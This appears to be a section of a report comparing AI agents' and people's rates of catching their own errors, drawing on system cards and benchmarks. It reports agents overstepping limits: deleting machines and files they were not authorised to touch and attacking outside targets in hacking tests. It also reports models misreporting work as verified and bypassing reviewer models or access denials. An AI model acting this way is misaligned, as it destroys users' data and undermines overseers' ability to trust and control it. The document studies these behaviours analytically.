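OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing and risks, describes how a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run a command that destroys data. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt such commands when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. It trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone.

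It also built a test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting such edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these scores for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the largest:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the user's data alone | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Left the data alone and did the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

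If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote data in 17% of them. In another 39%, it kept the data intact but got the task wrong, and in some of those runs it may never have reached a step that put anything at risk.

These scores are calculated per task, not per error, so they don't measure how often a model catches its own errors. A model that never considers overwriting a file gets the same score as one that drafts the command, sees the problem and withdraws it. To calculate a catch rate, testers would have to count the withdrawn drafts. They could find some of these in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Sol's reasoning describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5's. This method may work less well on the next model, Astra, whose reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

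For the same card, OpenAI tested models in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and resources that are easy to confuse. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model should stop and ask the user for approval.

| Model | Destructive actions, no policy | Destructive actions, with policy | All unintended outcomes, no policy | All unintended outcomes, with policy |
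|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The zeros are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the table omits the number of runs. Even after 300 runs without a destructive action, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Astra's rate of service disruption rose from 0.0% to 0.3% with the policy, more likely by chance than because of asking permission. Sol's 2.9% is far below the 17% from the overwriting test, so the rate depends heavily on the situation testers set up.

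The confirmation policy reduces harm without requiring the model to notice any error. The model asks for confirmation whether or not the deletion is correct, so the user has to spot the errors and may approve them by habit.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. It estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Of the tools flagged by the researchers' search that did have one, 93% could still run without an answer from a human, in some cases because the model can supply the confirmation itself. The application in which the agent runs may ask for confirmation instead. If it doesn't, the agent's own check is the only one before data is lost.

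*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers harm that follows from vague but innocent requests, such as "prepare the directory for a clean run", and excludes instructions that explicitly ask for the damage. An agent that deletes the user's own files after a vague request has made a mistake rather than a slip, so rereading the command would not reveal the error.

### Errors noticed from the output

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest counterpart to the human counts. It examined 1,259 recordings of agents browsing the web, editing documents and spreadsheets, and moving between applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The final count was 1,403 errors, and the agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help.

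In one recording, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that. A step is one round of reasoning, acting and seeing the result.

The agents visibly noticed and corrected 553 errors, or 39% of the total, either acknowledging the error or taking an action aimed at fixing it. They corrected another 172 as they continued the task, without visibly noticing the error. For example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already knows which product qualifies, and then chooses that product. The self-detection rate is therefore at least 39%, and higher if the agents also noticed some of the 678 errors they never corrected.

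Agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it. The median correction came two steps after the error in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Like the volunteers who maintained the auction site, agents often took longer to fix an error than to notice it.

Correcting an error one step later is soon enough to prevent harm if the agent typed text in the wrong field, but not if it deleted a table that had no backup. Duan and colleagues recorded whether agents resolved their errors but not whether the errors did damage, so the 52% is a correction rate that includes errors fixed after any delay.

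The results varied widely between models. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Model and tasks | Recordings | Errors | Put right | Errors left per 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 (46%) | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 (66%) | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 (61%) | 31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 (33%) | 49 |

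Sonnet 4.5 corrected a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but Kimi made fewer errors and left slightly fewer uncorrected. Sonnet 4.5 would rank first under human parity and Kimi under a harm budget, though the gap of four errors per 100 recordings could be due to chance.

The low rate for web tasks may be partly due to the records, which contain no screenshots and so gave the researchers less evidence that an agent had corrected an error. The web tasks also used a different model, so the comparison can't show that websites are harder than desktop software.

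The annotators may have missed some errors too. Agents completed only 60% of the tasks in which they corrected every marked error. In some of the rest, they may have run out of steps or lacked the ability to finish. But if they failed others because of unmarked errors, the true correction rate is below 52%.

Agents that had already recovered from one error corrected 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what they learned. Selection could produce the same pattern, because an agent that has recovered from typing in the wrong field has shown that it can handle that kind of error.

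The researchers also built a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the model, the program identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would stay uncorrected. If a company sent human help only when the program predicted that the agent wouldn't recover, at least a quarter of these errors would get no human help.

Errors are easiest to notice when the system reports them. Several benchmarks make tools fail on purpose to test how agents respond, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examines whether the agent retries the call, fixes it or stops. Software for building agents often helps them respond. Google's agent development kit, for example, has an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance for reflecting on the failure. These failures are limiting functions, but a command that deletes the wrong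 database usually succeeds, so the agent has no failure to respond to.

*LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, measures the share of calls after a visible failure in which the agent changes its approach instead of repeating the call or giving up. It also measures the share of writes that the agent follows with a read or a test within the next three steps. This second measure shows how often agents look for errors that produce no error message, but not whether they recognise them. The check comes after the write, so it can reveal a wrong deletion but can't prevent it.

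### Errors that people had to point out

OpenAI reports that a member of its staff authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a shared server. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

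GitLab's engineer also deleted data on the wrong machine, but he noticed the mistake himself and stopped the command. The model had better warning than he did, because the missing names were a limiting function that should have made it question whether it was looking in the right place. One human case and one model case are not enough to estimate how often either catches such errors.

Customers reported other losses. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, all when it had full access to the computer and no protective isolation. The model deleted the user's home directory while trying to change the setting for its location. Two developers had already complained publicly about files they couldn't recover. OpenAI called the error an "honest mistake" and said it was adding safeguards. The error rate can't be calculated without the number of sessions in which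 the model had full access.

People rely partly on an agent's reports to catch errors it misses. OpenAI found that Sol had written in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that it hadn't. Sol traced the false result to a script that inserted the expected answer, but only after it was challenged. OpenAI also found that Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra in tests designed to provoke false claims about coding work.

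Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than its earlier models to leave flawed code unreported, and that reckless and destructive actions had fallen substantially. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog and so a weaker source, quotes figures from a later Anthropic card. When asked to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 3.7% of the time.

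These figures measure whether models report errors honestly, not whether they detect them. A model that hides a failed test may well have detected the failure. But a false report of success removes the user's reason to check, so anyone is less likely to catch the error before it causes harm.

### Breaches that are not missed errors

Some destructive actions are violations rather than errors, so they don't belong in an error-detection rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive, so more self-checking would not help in these cases.

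A limiting function exposes an error only if the agent treats the block as a reason to stop, and agents sometimes work around the block instead. OpenAI tested what its models do after a reviewer model rejects a command as unsafe. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol retried a similar command or bypassed the reviewer in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. When the obstacle was a system warning, such as a denial of access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

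It is often unclear whether a case is a breach or a mistake. OpenAI says much of this behaviour occurs because models are eager to finish the task and read instructions too permissively, assuming they may do anything not explicitly forbidden. A model that wrongly assumes it has permission has made a mistake, which it could in principle notice.

Simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, summarised in the Astra card, suggest that explicit rules matter a great deal. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra therefore seems to have misjudged what was permitted in most of the 60 runs. But in a subset of runs that the institute examined, Astra always reasoned about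 what was in scope, and often went ahead anyway. It also often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on a real network could differ.

The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks taken from its own staff's work. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for behaviour that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra once changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live, because the user had asked for an emergency release of unreviewed code. Astra must have noticed the safeguard, but it may have thought the request covered the change. The flags include both oversights and deliberate actions, so even a full record of them would not give a detection rate.

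### Agents and people compared

The table sets the agent results beside the nearest human figures from earlier sections. None of the pairs is fully comparable.

| What was measured | People | Agents or models | When the agent noticed | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found on a second look | 9 of 31 (29%) in statistics problems | 4.3% to 10.8% of maths and factual errors | Before any command | Partly. Both start from errors already missed, but the people had instructions to check |
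| Effect of a prompt to pause | Aircraft engineers noticed 73% with the best prompt, 16% with none | "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89% | Before any command | No. The models' errors were mostly planted, and the blind spot is not a detection rate |
| Errors noticed in computer work | 96.5% in office work, 86% in a database task | At least 39% | Mostly from the output | Partly. Others counted the errors in both, but the human counts probably include many typing slips |
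| Errors put right | About 60% in SKYbrary's averages, 17% to 79% for server operators | 52% (55% desktop, 33% web) | Mostly from the output, when visible | Partly. Both include late repairs, but the tasks differ and the source of the 60% is uncertain |
| Time to put an error right | Typically 10 to 45 minutes after bringing down a website | Median of 2 or 3 steps | From the output | No. Steps have no fixed length, and the human errors were much more serious |
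| Data left intact in tests that tempt the agent to destroy it | No figure | 73% to 88% when users' edits were at risk, 97% to 100% in workplace tasks | Unknown, since the agent may never have planned the action | No. The tests count tasks instead of errors, and no people took them |
| Errors that someone else noticed first | 43% for trainee controllers | Single cases only | After a person objected | No. The agent cases have no denominator |
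| Catch rate before harm | No measured rate | No measured rate | Not measured | No |

The mix of errors could easily account for the gap between the correction rates of 60% and 52%, since it alone can move the human rate between 39% and 68%. Duan and colleagues studied models older than GPT-5.6 and Astra, so newer agents may correct more of their errors.
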